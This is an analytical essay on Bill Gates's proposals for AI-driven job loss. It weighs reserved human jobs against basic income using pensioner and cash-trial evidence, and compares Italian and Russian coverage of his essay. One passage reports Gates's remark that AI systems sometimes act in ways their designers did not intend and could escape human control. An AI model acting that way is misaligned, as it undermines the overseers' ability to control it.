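Trade matters much less for most of the work that Gates seems to want to reserve permanently. A robot in Osaka can't visit a nursing home resident in Seattle at mealtime, and a court won't have its cases decided abroad. Construction is partly exposed to trade, because a house has to be assembled on site but a foreign factory can make the walls. Teaching and mental health care are more exposed than they look. Even if a country put a person in charge of every classroom and clinic, its citizens could still pay a foreign company for an AI tutor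 or therapist.

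## Should society protect jobs or pay people without them?

Gates wants governments to keep some work for people and strengthen the safety net for those who lose their jobs. He does not propose a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no means test or work requirement. The British columnist Stephen Bush sided with Gates, preferring reserved jobs to a basic income because of how pensioners behave. His evidence suggests that most people want something useful to do, but it is much weaker support for keeping machines out of paid jobs.

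### What Gates thinks of basic income

In the essay, Gates writes that employment pays for most people's basic needs and is also "a key source of dignity and social connection". He mentions research suggesting that factory closures in parts of the United States contributed to a rise in opioid overdose deaths, and asks readers to imagine similar pressure on workers across the country.

But a factory closure takes away people's wages and their work at the same time. A government could repair much of the harm with payments if most of it comes from losing the wage, but not if most of it comes from losing the work. To separate the two effects, we need to look at people who have an income but no job.

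Gates discussed basic income in 2017 while answering questions on Reddit. "Even the U.S. isn't rich enough to allow people not to work," he wrote, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why we're not ready for basic income*. He expected countries to become rich enough eventually, but until then he preferred measures like the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the pay of low earners in the United States and gives nothing to people with no earnings.

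His other reason was that a lot of work still needed doing, such as helping older people, helping children with special needs and having more adults in education. He now gives similar examples of work that should stay with people, but his argument has changed. In 2017 he seems to have assumed that people would still do this work. In his December 2026 letter to Congress, Gates writes that AI will soon be "substantially better than people at most tasks", so people may keep such work only if society decides they should.

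AI may also weaken his first reason by making countries richer, but they might not share the money. In his January 2026 annual letter, Gates questioned whether generosity would grow as the world became wealthier (Fortune, 2026).

*Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) lists all seven steps in Gates's December letter, and basic income is still not one of them. Gates asks Congress to pay for retraining, track job losses and consider tax incentives for employing people. To show that the federal government can act on a large enough scale, he cites the jobs it created during the Great Depression, the education it gave veterans after the Second World War and the trillions of dollars it spent during the Covid pandemic. The first two programmes gave people work or education as well as money. The pandemic spending came closest to a basic income, though only for a short time, because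 it included cheques for most American households with no work required.

The AI governance scholar Joanna Bryson wrote in her reply to the essay that if Gates cares about inequality, he will mention redistribution at some point. Gates does propose taxing AI and spending the money on people who lose work or wages, but he doesn't say how much he would redistribute.

### Bush's argument from pensioners

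The Business Times of Singapore published Bush's column on 1 September, less than a week after the essay. Two days later, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan printed an Arabic version credited to the Financial Times, where Bush is a columnist.

Bush (2026), in *A real-world trial for work in the age of AI*, distinguishes jobs from work. Earlier technologies destroyed jobs, he writes, but created at least as many new ones, so there was still plenty of work. AI may or may not do the same. If it speeds up research on robots, machines could soon take over even the occupations that now look safe. He considers two possible responses, either Human Reserved or a life of leisure paid for by a basic income.

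Bush thinks most trials of basic income tell us little, because the payments aren't universal, aren't enough to cover the basics and in some cases hardly count as an income. He proposes the state pension as a better trial. Rich countries already pay cash to millions of old people without asking them to work, so we can look at what pensioners do. He leaves out pensioners who have to keep working because they are poor or lack secure housing.

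According to the version in Al Bayan, most of the other pensioners keep busy rather than sit around enjoying the state's generosity. In Britain, many carry on working past pension age, a few because they like the job and others for the company. Many more do unpaid work that someone would otherwise be paid to do, such as looking after children, running residents' associations, sitting as volunteer magistrates and guiding visitors around museums. Some pensioners do none of this and enjoy travelling, reading and going to concerts, but others spend their days on the internet and drift into extreme politics.

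Bush concludes that a more generous welfare state may be essential if AI leaves fewer paid jobs, but that most people will still need some kind of work, paid or unpaid, to feel well. He worries most about the young, who are more likely than pensioners to turn to violence if they adopt an extreme ideology. He therefore thinks Gates is right to defend reserved jobs. He compares them with the minimum wage and limits on unfair dismissal, which he considers worth their economic cost.

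The column contains no figures, so a reader can't tell how many pensioners volunteer and how many become extremists. It also doesn't show that stopping work caused the extremism. Some of those pensioners may have held the same views while they had jobs, or become lonely for other reasons, such as the death of a spouse.

Bush's evidence also doesn't fully support the conclusion about Gates. The pensioners Bush admires found useful work without a law reserving it for them. If others would do the same, a government could give them an income and let machines take the paid jobs. For the pensioners' example to support Human Reserved jobs, Bush needs to show that there wouldn't be enough worthwhile work left.

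That is possible, because machines could take over unpaid work too. A museum with a good AI guide may not need volunteers. A government might then have to reserve some unpaid activities as well. Bush's volunteer magistrates are similar to the jury service that Gates mentioned to Axios. Reserving unpaid activities would be a rather different policy from protecting a builder's wages.

### Would younger people behave like pensioners?

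Life without a job is probably easier for pensioners than for displaced workers. Many pensioners have savings and own their homes. They have had decades to make friends and learn skills, which is partly why residents' associations want them. The British state pension isn't quite unconditional either, since a full one normally requires 35 years of contributions or credits. A retired teacher can therefore see the pension as earned, which is not how a 25-year-old who has never found a job, and may have 60 years to fill, can see a basic income.

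But old people are more likely to be ill or tired, so younger people with the same income might do more with their time.

Perhaps the most important difference is that people don't expect a 70-year-old to have a job. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb examined this in *Changing Identity* (2014). They compared people's satisfaction with life before and after retirement, using a German survey that interviews the same people every year. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied afterwards as before. Unemployed people became considerably more satisfied when they retired, even though they still had no job.

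Retirement changed what these people were expected to do without giving them any work, which suggests that part of the misery of unemployment comes from feeling that you ought to have a job. A basic income might relieve some of that feeling, because employed people would receive it too. But if most adults still worked, those without jobs might feel much as unemployed people do now. The study supports Bush's view that an income alone may not be enough, but it also suggests that a change in social expectations could provide some of the benefits he wants from reserved jobs.

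In *The Mortality Effects of Retirement* (2018), however, Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found that deaths among American men rose by about 2% immediately after age 62. The change among women was smaller and too uncertain to interpret. Americans can first claim a Social Security pension at 62, and about a third do so immediately. Fitzpatrick and Moore used death records for the whole United States to compare people just below that age with people just above it, who should otherwise be almost identical.

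Most men don't retire on their 62nd birthday, so if retirement caused the increase, the risk to those who did must have risen by considerably more than 2%. Fitzpatrick and Moore connect the increase with leaving work and the changes in how people live afterwards. They can't show that the men died for lack of purpose, since men who stop work may also move less or smoke more. Still, some of these men seem to have done badly even though they had a pension and a respectable reason to stop.

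### What people did with $1,000 a month

Cash trials avoid some of these problems because they include people of working age. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman helped to fund, ran the largest in the United States. According to Social Europe (2024), 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois began receiving $1,000 a month in 2020. The payments lasted three years, and recipients could spend them as they wished. OpenResearch chose the recipients at random and compared them with 2,000 similar people who received $50 a month.

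Mureithi (2026) reports for the Basic Income Earth Network, in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, that the recipients worked about 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group. That is around 70 hours a year, or less than two full-time weeks. More than half of their extra spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport. Their physical health didn't improve significantly, and some of the gains in wellbeing shrank after the first year.

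So people didn't abandon their jobs when they were given money. But the trial also offers little support for Bush's picture of busy volunteers. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, by Eva Vivalt and colleagues, found that recipients' time use increased most for leisure. That may be sensible for a tired parent with two jobs, but it isn't evidence that people who work less will start running residents' associations.

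The trial also can't show what would happen if AI had taken the jobs. The recipients could keep working, and most needed to, because $12,000 a year isn't enough for most families to live on. They also knew the payments would end, which made it risky to give up a job. Pensioners have a permanent income, but they are older than the people in the trial, so neither group is in the position of a 30-year-old with a permanent income and no prospect of a job.

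The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, accepts that trials paying selected people temporarily differ from a universal payment, but points out that they also leave out the taxes needed to fund one. It calculates that paying £1,000 a month to all 69.6 million people in Britain would cost £835 billion a year, almost four times the budget of the National Health Service. The net cost would be lower, though still very large, if the government took the money back from well-paid people through higher taxes and stopped paying pensions separately.

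Funding is another weakness of the pension as a trial. A full British state pension is worth about £12,500 a year, slightly more than the payment Cato considers, but only around 13 million people receive a state pension. Everybody else helps to pay for it, mostly from their earnings. If far fewer people had earnings, the government would need to find the money elsewhere, perhaps from the taxes on AI that Gates wants.

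### Would basic income make people miserable?

In late August, The Spectator published Sarah Beth Spraggins's *Universal Basic Income (UBI) will make us miserable* (2026), which also used retirees to argue against basic income. Spraggins is answering Elon Musk, who had called a "universal high income" paid by the federal government the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. She doesn't mention Gates or his essay.

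Spraggins writes that retirees are "often adrift" without the structure of work, while Bush mostly saw them keeping busy. Both could be right about different retirees, but neither gives figures. The German study suggests that retiring from a job leaves the average person neither adrift nor greatly improved.

Her main example is the American housewives of the 1950s and 1960s whom Betty Friedan described in *The Feminine Mystique*. They had labour-saving appliances and husbands who supported them, and many were desperately unhappy. They are a better comparison than pensioners in one respect, because some were only 25 to 35. However, their money came from their husbands, and many employers didn't want them. A basic income would give each person their own money and wouldn't stop anybody from looking for work. Friedan's readers could reasonably conclude that these women needed independence as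 much as something to do.

Spraggins also cites research linking male unemployment to suicide and substance abuse. She admits that the pressure on men to be breadwinners is part of the explanation. Unemployed men have usually lost a wage too, so this evidence has the same weakness as Gates's example of factory closures.

Others use the example of pensioners to argue for a basic income. The New World, a British magazine, suggests thinking of such schemes as "pensions paid early". It wants trials to find out whether people who don't have to work would volunteer, learn new skills or spend more time on their children's education. Bush praises pensioners for much the same activities. He and the magazine differ mainly on whether people would find enough such activities without help, and the example of pensioners can't settle that question.

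### A particular job or any job

Someone can value work and still oppose protecting existing jobs. An earlier Financial Times column, *UBI fans must remember a job is about more than the money*, argues that a job is good in itself because it gives people a routine, new acquaintances and sometimes a sense of meaning. The writer would even rather give up AI than accept a world where most people were paid to do nothing. But the column concludes that governments should protect everyone's chance of having some job, rather than worry about protecting "my job or your job".

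On that view, a government should help Gates's 55-year-old construction worker find other work, perhaps by topping up the pay, rather than keep robots off the building site. Gates's doubt that such a worker would find the alternative fulfilling is at most a reason for temporary protection.

Basic income could also create some jobs. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN) describes an older argument by the Financial Times writer Martin Sandbu, who agrees that jobs matter beyond their pay. He argues that people would spend a basic income, and that companies would hire workers to serve them. This could create many jobs if people spend the money on carers, music teachers or restaurant meals, but few if they buy goods that robots make.

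City AM's *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse* raises a difficulty with the second case, which is that extra cash could push up the price of services that depend on people without increasing their supply. It probably would at first, but higher prices could also pay for higher wages, and displaced workers might then move into care, as Etzioni wants. City AM also reports that Altman said in April that he no longer believed in basic income as much as he once had. OpenAI's suggestions that month included better unemployment insurance, help for people moving into "human-centred work" and a public fund to share wealth. These are closer to Gates's mixture of work and support than basic income is.

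In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, Bryson (2025) adds a reason to prefer employment, arguing that a job gives people security because somebody depends on them. A government that pays people it doesn't need could stop when money gets short. Pensioners have some protection from this because they vote in large numbers and believe they have earned their pensions. People on a basic income could vote too, but they couldn't strike if they produced nothing.

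How much a society can afford to pay people instead of protecting their jobs also depends on how cheap the machines are. Gates compares a worker paid $20 an hour with a robot that costs $10 an hour. Over 2,000 hours a year, the worker earns $40,000 and the robot saves the employer $20,000. Even if the government took the whole saving and gave it to the worker, the payment would replace only half the wage. A universal payment would leave the worker with less, because the saving would be shared with everyone else.

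If the robot's cost fell to $2 an hour, it would save $36,000 a year, enough to replace 90% of the worker's $40,000 wage. Banning the robot would then cost society that $36,000 each year. Protecting the job is therefore cheapest in the early years, when the savings would cover the smallest share of the wage. Later, the ban would be worthwhile only if the worker valued the job itself very highly. This favours protecting some jobs during the transition and moving towards larger payments as machines improve, which is compatible with Gates's 2017 view that countries would one day be rich enough to let people stop working.

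## How did Italian, Czech, Swedish and Russian media present the essay?

In Italy, the newspaper il Foglio and the publisher ESTE printed Gates's own words in translation without commentary. Russian outlets mostly ran short news items about his warnings, although a radio station's columnist and a computing publisher also discussed his proposals. These articles are too few to show what Italians or Russians in general thought of the essay. None of them is Czech or Swedish, but media in those countries may still have covered it.

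### Gates in Italian

Il Foglio published *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026) on 31 August, five days after the essay. A one-sentence introduction describes it as extensive extracts in Italian translation. The newspaper's website also has an English version labelled "Translated by AI", in which Gates's words have been translated into Italian and back.

Il Foglio's summary says only that the transition needs a global response and that both the opportunities and the risks could be extraordinary. Neither the summary nor the headline mentions a tax, reserved jobs or a new institution. Il Foglio gives Gates's optimism more space than most headlines elsewhere did. His passage about needing both deep concern and realistic optimism appears three times on the page.

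Il Foglio shortened Gates's essay of nearly 6,000 words but kept all three risks and all three proposals, in his order. It marked some of its cuts with dots in brackets. One of these cuts removed his disclosure that he still has money in the technology industry and works with AI companies, along with his invitation to readers to judge whether this biases him. The introduction calls him Microsoft's co-founder, so readers could still guess at a connection. Another cut removed his reply to economists who call his proposed tax inefficient, his admission that it is only part of the answer, and his list of who should receive the money.

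Il Foglio didn't mark other cuts, including the most important one, Gates's statement that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down globally. The paper joined the sentences before and after it into one paragraph. The abridged *Guest essay* on Stu Bykofsky's website dropped the same statement, so readers of either version would not learn from it that Gates had considered a slowdown.

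The newspaper also left out the paragraph in which Gates writes that AI systems already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend, and that people could lose control of them. That section's heading still mentions harm by AIs, but nothing under it explains how they might cause harm.

Il Foglio's cuts change Human Reserved more than they change the other proposals. The paper keeps the story of the carers who looked after Gates's father, and the questions he can't answer about who would decide and how to stop companies from cheating. It omits the 55-year-old construction worker, the robot that delivers a diagnosis, Japan's robot carers and the suggestion of phasing AI in over years or decades. These cuts remove the temporary protection for people who can't easily change jobs, which Etzioni objected to. A reader would reasonably conclude that Gates wants to keep machines out of care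 work for good.

His first proposal, for new institutions, also became vaguer in Il Foglio. The paper includes the comparison with the reorganisation after 11 September 2001 and the three models for a global body. But it drops what Gates wants leaders to do now, which is to meet regularly with experts and workers and to begin talks among the countries that host the main AI developers.

ESTE's complete translation has none of these gaps, and it keeps Gates's links to his sources. It does not give the translator's name or the date of publication.

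Neither il Foglio's version nor ESTE's mentions an Italian economist, politician or law. The nearest thing to a local reference is Gates's praise for Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, which he says lays solid foundations for the work ahead. Both versions keep that passage.

### A few words that changed

Most of the translation is close to the English, but the two versions differ in some wording that is very important to Gates's proposal.

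| Gates's English | ESTE | Il Foglio, in its English version |
|---|---|---|
| Human Reserved | Human Reserved (*riservato agli umani*, "reserved for humans") | Human Reserved |
| irreplaceably human | *irrimediabilmente umano*, "irremediably human" | irreplaceably human |
| slow the rush "a little" | *un po'*, "a little" | at least partially |
| targeted | *mirata*, "targeted" | calibrated |
| payroll taxes | *contributi previdenziali*, "social security contributions" | social security contributions and employment taxes |

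ESTE's one clear slip is describing the care Gates's father received as *irrimediabilmente* human. Italians normally use the word for something bad that nobody can put right, such as a watch broken beyond repair, so the passage literally says that the care was hopelessly human. Gates's gratitude is obvious from the surrounding sentences, so few readers would have been misled for long.

Il Foglio's changes make the tax sound more effective than Gates had promised. Gates wrote "a little", but Il Foglio wrote "at least partially", which could mean that the tax would stop half of companies from replacing people, much more than he had claimed.

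"Calibrated" suggests a different design from "targeted". A targeted tax might exempt a hospital's diagnostic software and charge a call centre the full rate, while a calibrated tax might charge both at a rate low enough for the hospital to keep using the software. The calibrated tax would be easier to collect, because officials wouldn't need to know what anyone used the AI for, but it would protect call centre workers less. Il Foglio's English went through two translations, and either could have introduced these changes.

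"Social security contributions" is a sensible Italian equivalent for payroll taxes, but it will make Italian readers think of much larger sums. Italian employers typically pay contributions of around 30% of gross wages, compared with 7.65% in the United States. Gates's complaint that the tax system favours machines may therefore be stronger in Italy than in the United States, depending on how Italy taxes machines. Neither il Foglio nor ESTE points this out.

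The Italian word also sounds less like a tax. Workers' contributions help determine their pensions, and a robot will never draw one. An Italian could therefore reply to Gates that it is not unfair for a robot's owner to pay no contributions. That would not refute his argument, because today's contributions also pay today's pensioners, and that money would still have to come from somewhere.

Both versions keep the English word "token". Italians also use it for the small device that produces passwords for online banking, and ESTE avoids confusion by writing *token dell'AI*. Neither version defines the term, though ESTE keeps Gates's link to Nvidia's explanation.

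In both versions, the heading over the tax proposal is about rebalancing taxation between labour and capital. The heading is more informative than many of the news stories about the proposal. It presents the tax mainly as a correction to the tax code, although the text below it also mentions slowing automation and raising money.

### Warnings in the Russian news

RT, the Russian state-funded broadcaster, reported the essay quickly. Its Russian-language website published a story at 12:41 p.m. Moscow time (5:41 a.m. in New York) on 26 August, with the headline, in translation, "Bill Gates: AI development is outpacing society's readiness for its consequences".

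That closely resembles the opening of Axios's story, which described the technology as advancing faster than governments and society were preparing for its consequences. RT then reports Gates's view that there is a "very high probability" of a negative result on the current course. This also matches what he told Axios, not what he wrote in the essay, but RT omits that he meant a net negative outcome, in which the harm exceeds the benefit. Almost any important technology has some negative results, so without "net" his warning seems much less alarming.

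BFM.ru, the website of the radio station Business FM, ran a news item the same day under the headline "Bill Gates warned of three main risks of AI development". It listed the risks as the loss of some jobs for young employees, the use of AI in cyberattacks and fraud, and harm to children and culture. Gates is especially worried about young workers, but he expects job losses well beyond them, including in construction and hospitality. His third risk is about children and human relationships, which "culture" could loosely describe, though the word might also lead readers to expect a complaint about AI-generated films and music.

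The state-owned news agency RIA Novosti published two stories on Gates's comments, two minutes apart, on the evening of 27 August. The first was headlined "Gates called AI the most dangerous tool ever created". RIA Novosti added in its summary that people therefore can't leave control of AI solely to its developers. The second was *IT-компании боятся публично говорить об опасениях из-за ИИ, заявил Гейтс* (2026) ("IT companies are afraid to speak publicly about their worries over AI, Gates said").

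Both stories correspond to things Gates told the New York Times in an interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted. The remark about control is the closest these RIA headlines and summaries come to one of his proposals, since he wants elected officials and the public to make the decisions instead of AI companies. RIA's other headline makes the companies themselves sound frightened, whereas Gates said that people inside them were worried but kept quiet to avoid endangering fundraising. RIA's summary is closer to this because it refers to representatives of the industry.

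On 25 September, RIA reported that AI could lead to the deaths of a billion people, according to Gates. Its headline kept the word "could", which presents the deaths as a possibility, not a forecast. The story is tagged "NBC" and "Politico", so RIA was probably rewriting American coverage of a later interview. The Washington Examiner used the same figure in a headline. The figure isn't in the essay, where Gates discusses biological weapons but doesn't estimate how many people they might kill.

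Axios and the New York Times chose the same remarks before RT and RIA did, so the two Russian state outlets could have arrived at these headlines just by following them. Quoting an American billionaire on the dangers of a mostly American industry therefore isn't clear evidence of a political purpose, and the stories are better evidence of where Russian newsrooms got their material than of what the Russian government thinks about AI.

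### Did Russian outlets think he wanted a slowdown?

Life.ru, a news site, published a story on 15 September headlined "'Time is needed': Bill Gates warned about the risks of AI developing too fast". The site says it operates with financial support from Russia's Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media, but there is no sign that the ministry was involved in this story.

The quotation fits the essay, in which Gates writes that people need time to prepare for the upheaval ahead. The rest of Life.ru's headline, though, suggests that he is asking for a delay. Gates would welcome a delay if he thought one were possible, but he asks governments to start preparing now.

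AiF, a newspaper that the Moscow city government bought in 2014, published its story the same day, under a headline saying that Gates supported a deliberate slowdown. Two Russian outlets returned to the subject together nearly three weeks after the essay, which suggests that they used the same source.

AiF's headline is a little more defensible in Russian than in English. Its word for development, *развитие*, can mean a thing's growth or progress as well as the work of building it. Russian has separate words for developing a product (*разработка*) and for putting a technology to use (*внедрение*). Slowing the *развитие* of AI could therefore mean that companies take longer over new models or that the technology spreads less quickly. Gates proposed only to slow the replacement of workers. The Russian word doesn't rule out that reading, but most people who saw the headline would probably think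 first of the technology itself.

Georgy Bovt, a political commentator, gave the most surprising account of Gates's position in a column BFM published late on 26 August. According to the summary under the headline, Gates sees a universal programme to slow AI down as the only effective way to counter the risks, but doesn't believe anyone will carry it out.

The second half is accurate, since Gates does doubt that a global slowdown will happen. But he doesn't call it the only effective remedy, and he makes three proposals that don't depend on it. Bovt could reasonably find those proposals inadequate, and Gates's own list of unanswered questions gives that opinion some support, but the summary attributes the opinion to Gates. Anyone who read only this summary would think a slowdown was all Gates had to offer. Il Foglio's readers never saw his sentence about it.

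### A nature reserve for people

Bovt's headline, "Bill Gates proposes creating a nature reserve for man", does mention one of the three proposals. The Russian word for the reserve, *заповедник*, means a strictly protected area where the state forbids most human activity.

Gates does compare Human Reserved to nature reserves. In the passage that HRD quotes, the protected land stands for the work reserved for people, the buildings and roads stand for machines, and people decide to leave the land undeveloped. Bovt's headline instead puts people inside the reserve, like an endangered species that could no longer survive in the wild.

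The joke is good and contains a fair criticism. If a construction worker keeps a job only because the law forbids a cheaper robot, the law is protecting the worker from competition, much as a reserve protects an animal from hunters. The worker might find that humiliating. The criticism applies less well to the people who cared for Gates's father, because Gates thinks a robot couldn't have done their work.

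The comparison works in English and Italian because "reserved" and "reserve" are nearly the same word in both languages (*riservato* and *riserva* in Italian). Russian has no such pair, so a translator has to choose one meaning. Bovt's headline refers to a nature reserve. Open Systems, a Russian publisher of computing magazines, chose *зарезервированных для людей*, "reserved for people", which sounds more like a restaurant booking than a nature reserve.

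### A sceptical view from Open Systems

Open Systems published an unsigned commentary on 3 September under the headline "Bill Gates proposed taxing AI to save jobs". It is the only one of the Russian pieces that examines the proposals in any detail, but few people seem to have read it. A counter on its page showed 110 readings.

The writer doubts that Gates has only just realised AI could be a problem, and suggests he is less afraid of AI itself than of people who could do something about it but believe the market will sort everything out. The essay partly supports this. Gates complains that leaders aren't preparing, and he expects market forces to speed up automation unless somebody intervenes. But he is clearly frightened of the technology too, particularly of how it could help someone plan a cyberattack or design a disease.

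The commentary calls Human Reserved more a rhetorical device than a plan of action. It also calls it the first of Gates's proposals, when it is his second, and doesn't mention the new institutions he ranks first. Leaving them out makes the rest of his proposals look weaker, because one of the writer's objections is that nobody knows who would decide which jobs to reserve or who would enforce the decision. Gates would presumably give at least some of that work to the institutions, though he doesn't say so.

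Open Systems praises the idea of setting aside occupations "for which only people are suited", such as caring and teaching. This changes Gates's meaning, because he also wants to reserve work that machines can do, such as telling a patient about an incurable disease. But Gates used similar reasoning when he told Axios that people are better suited to childcare and jury service.

The writer praises the idea, then calls it dystopian and rather creepy without explaining why. Perhaps the writer is disturbed by the thought of an official list of things humans may still do, or feels the same discomfort that Bovt joked about.

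Open Systems takes the tax more seriously. The writer expects arguments over it and wonders whether big business would oppose it, but thinks the millions of voters who fear AI would probably approve. The writer doesn't say which country's voters these are, uses ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples, and doesn't mention Russian chatbots or Russian tax law. The writer also cites only Gates's recent publication. These details suggest that the writer may have adapted an American column.

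Gates wants to tax AI tokens and robots, while Open Systems describes a tax on tokens and on robots that run on AI. Open Systems' wording would exempt a welding arm in a car factory that replaces workers by repeating a fixed sequence of movements, without using any AI. Gates doesn't define a robot, so it's unclear whether he would want to tax the arm.

The writer also says that employers pay taxes on their wage bill but can write off spending on AI as a business cost. Gates complained that an employer can usually deduct a robot's price immediately. The commentary omits the timing, which leaves the tax on wages as the only difference. It also doesn't mention that Russian employers pay about four times the American percentage on most wages, which might have interested its readers. Their standard rate of social contributions is 30%, up to an annual limit on each worker's earnings.

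According to Open Systems, a token tax could remove the incentive to replace people with chatbots. That would be a far bigger effect than the slight slowing Gates expects.

The commentary ends with practical objections. Tokens from different models aren't alike and don't cost the same, so the writer asks how tax law would keep up as new models appear. The writer also asks whether some tokens would be exempt and whether companies would find loopholes. Gates has already answered the question about exemptions in principle, since he wants to spare uses that make medicine and education cheaper. But exemptions would create many loopholes. If tokens used for teaching were untaxed, for example, a company could describe its customer service chatbot as a tutor.
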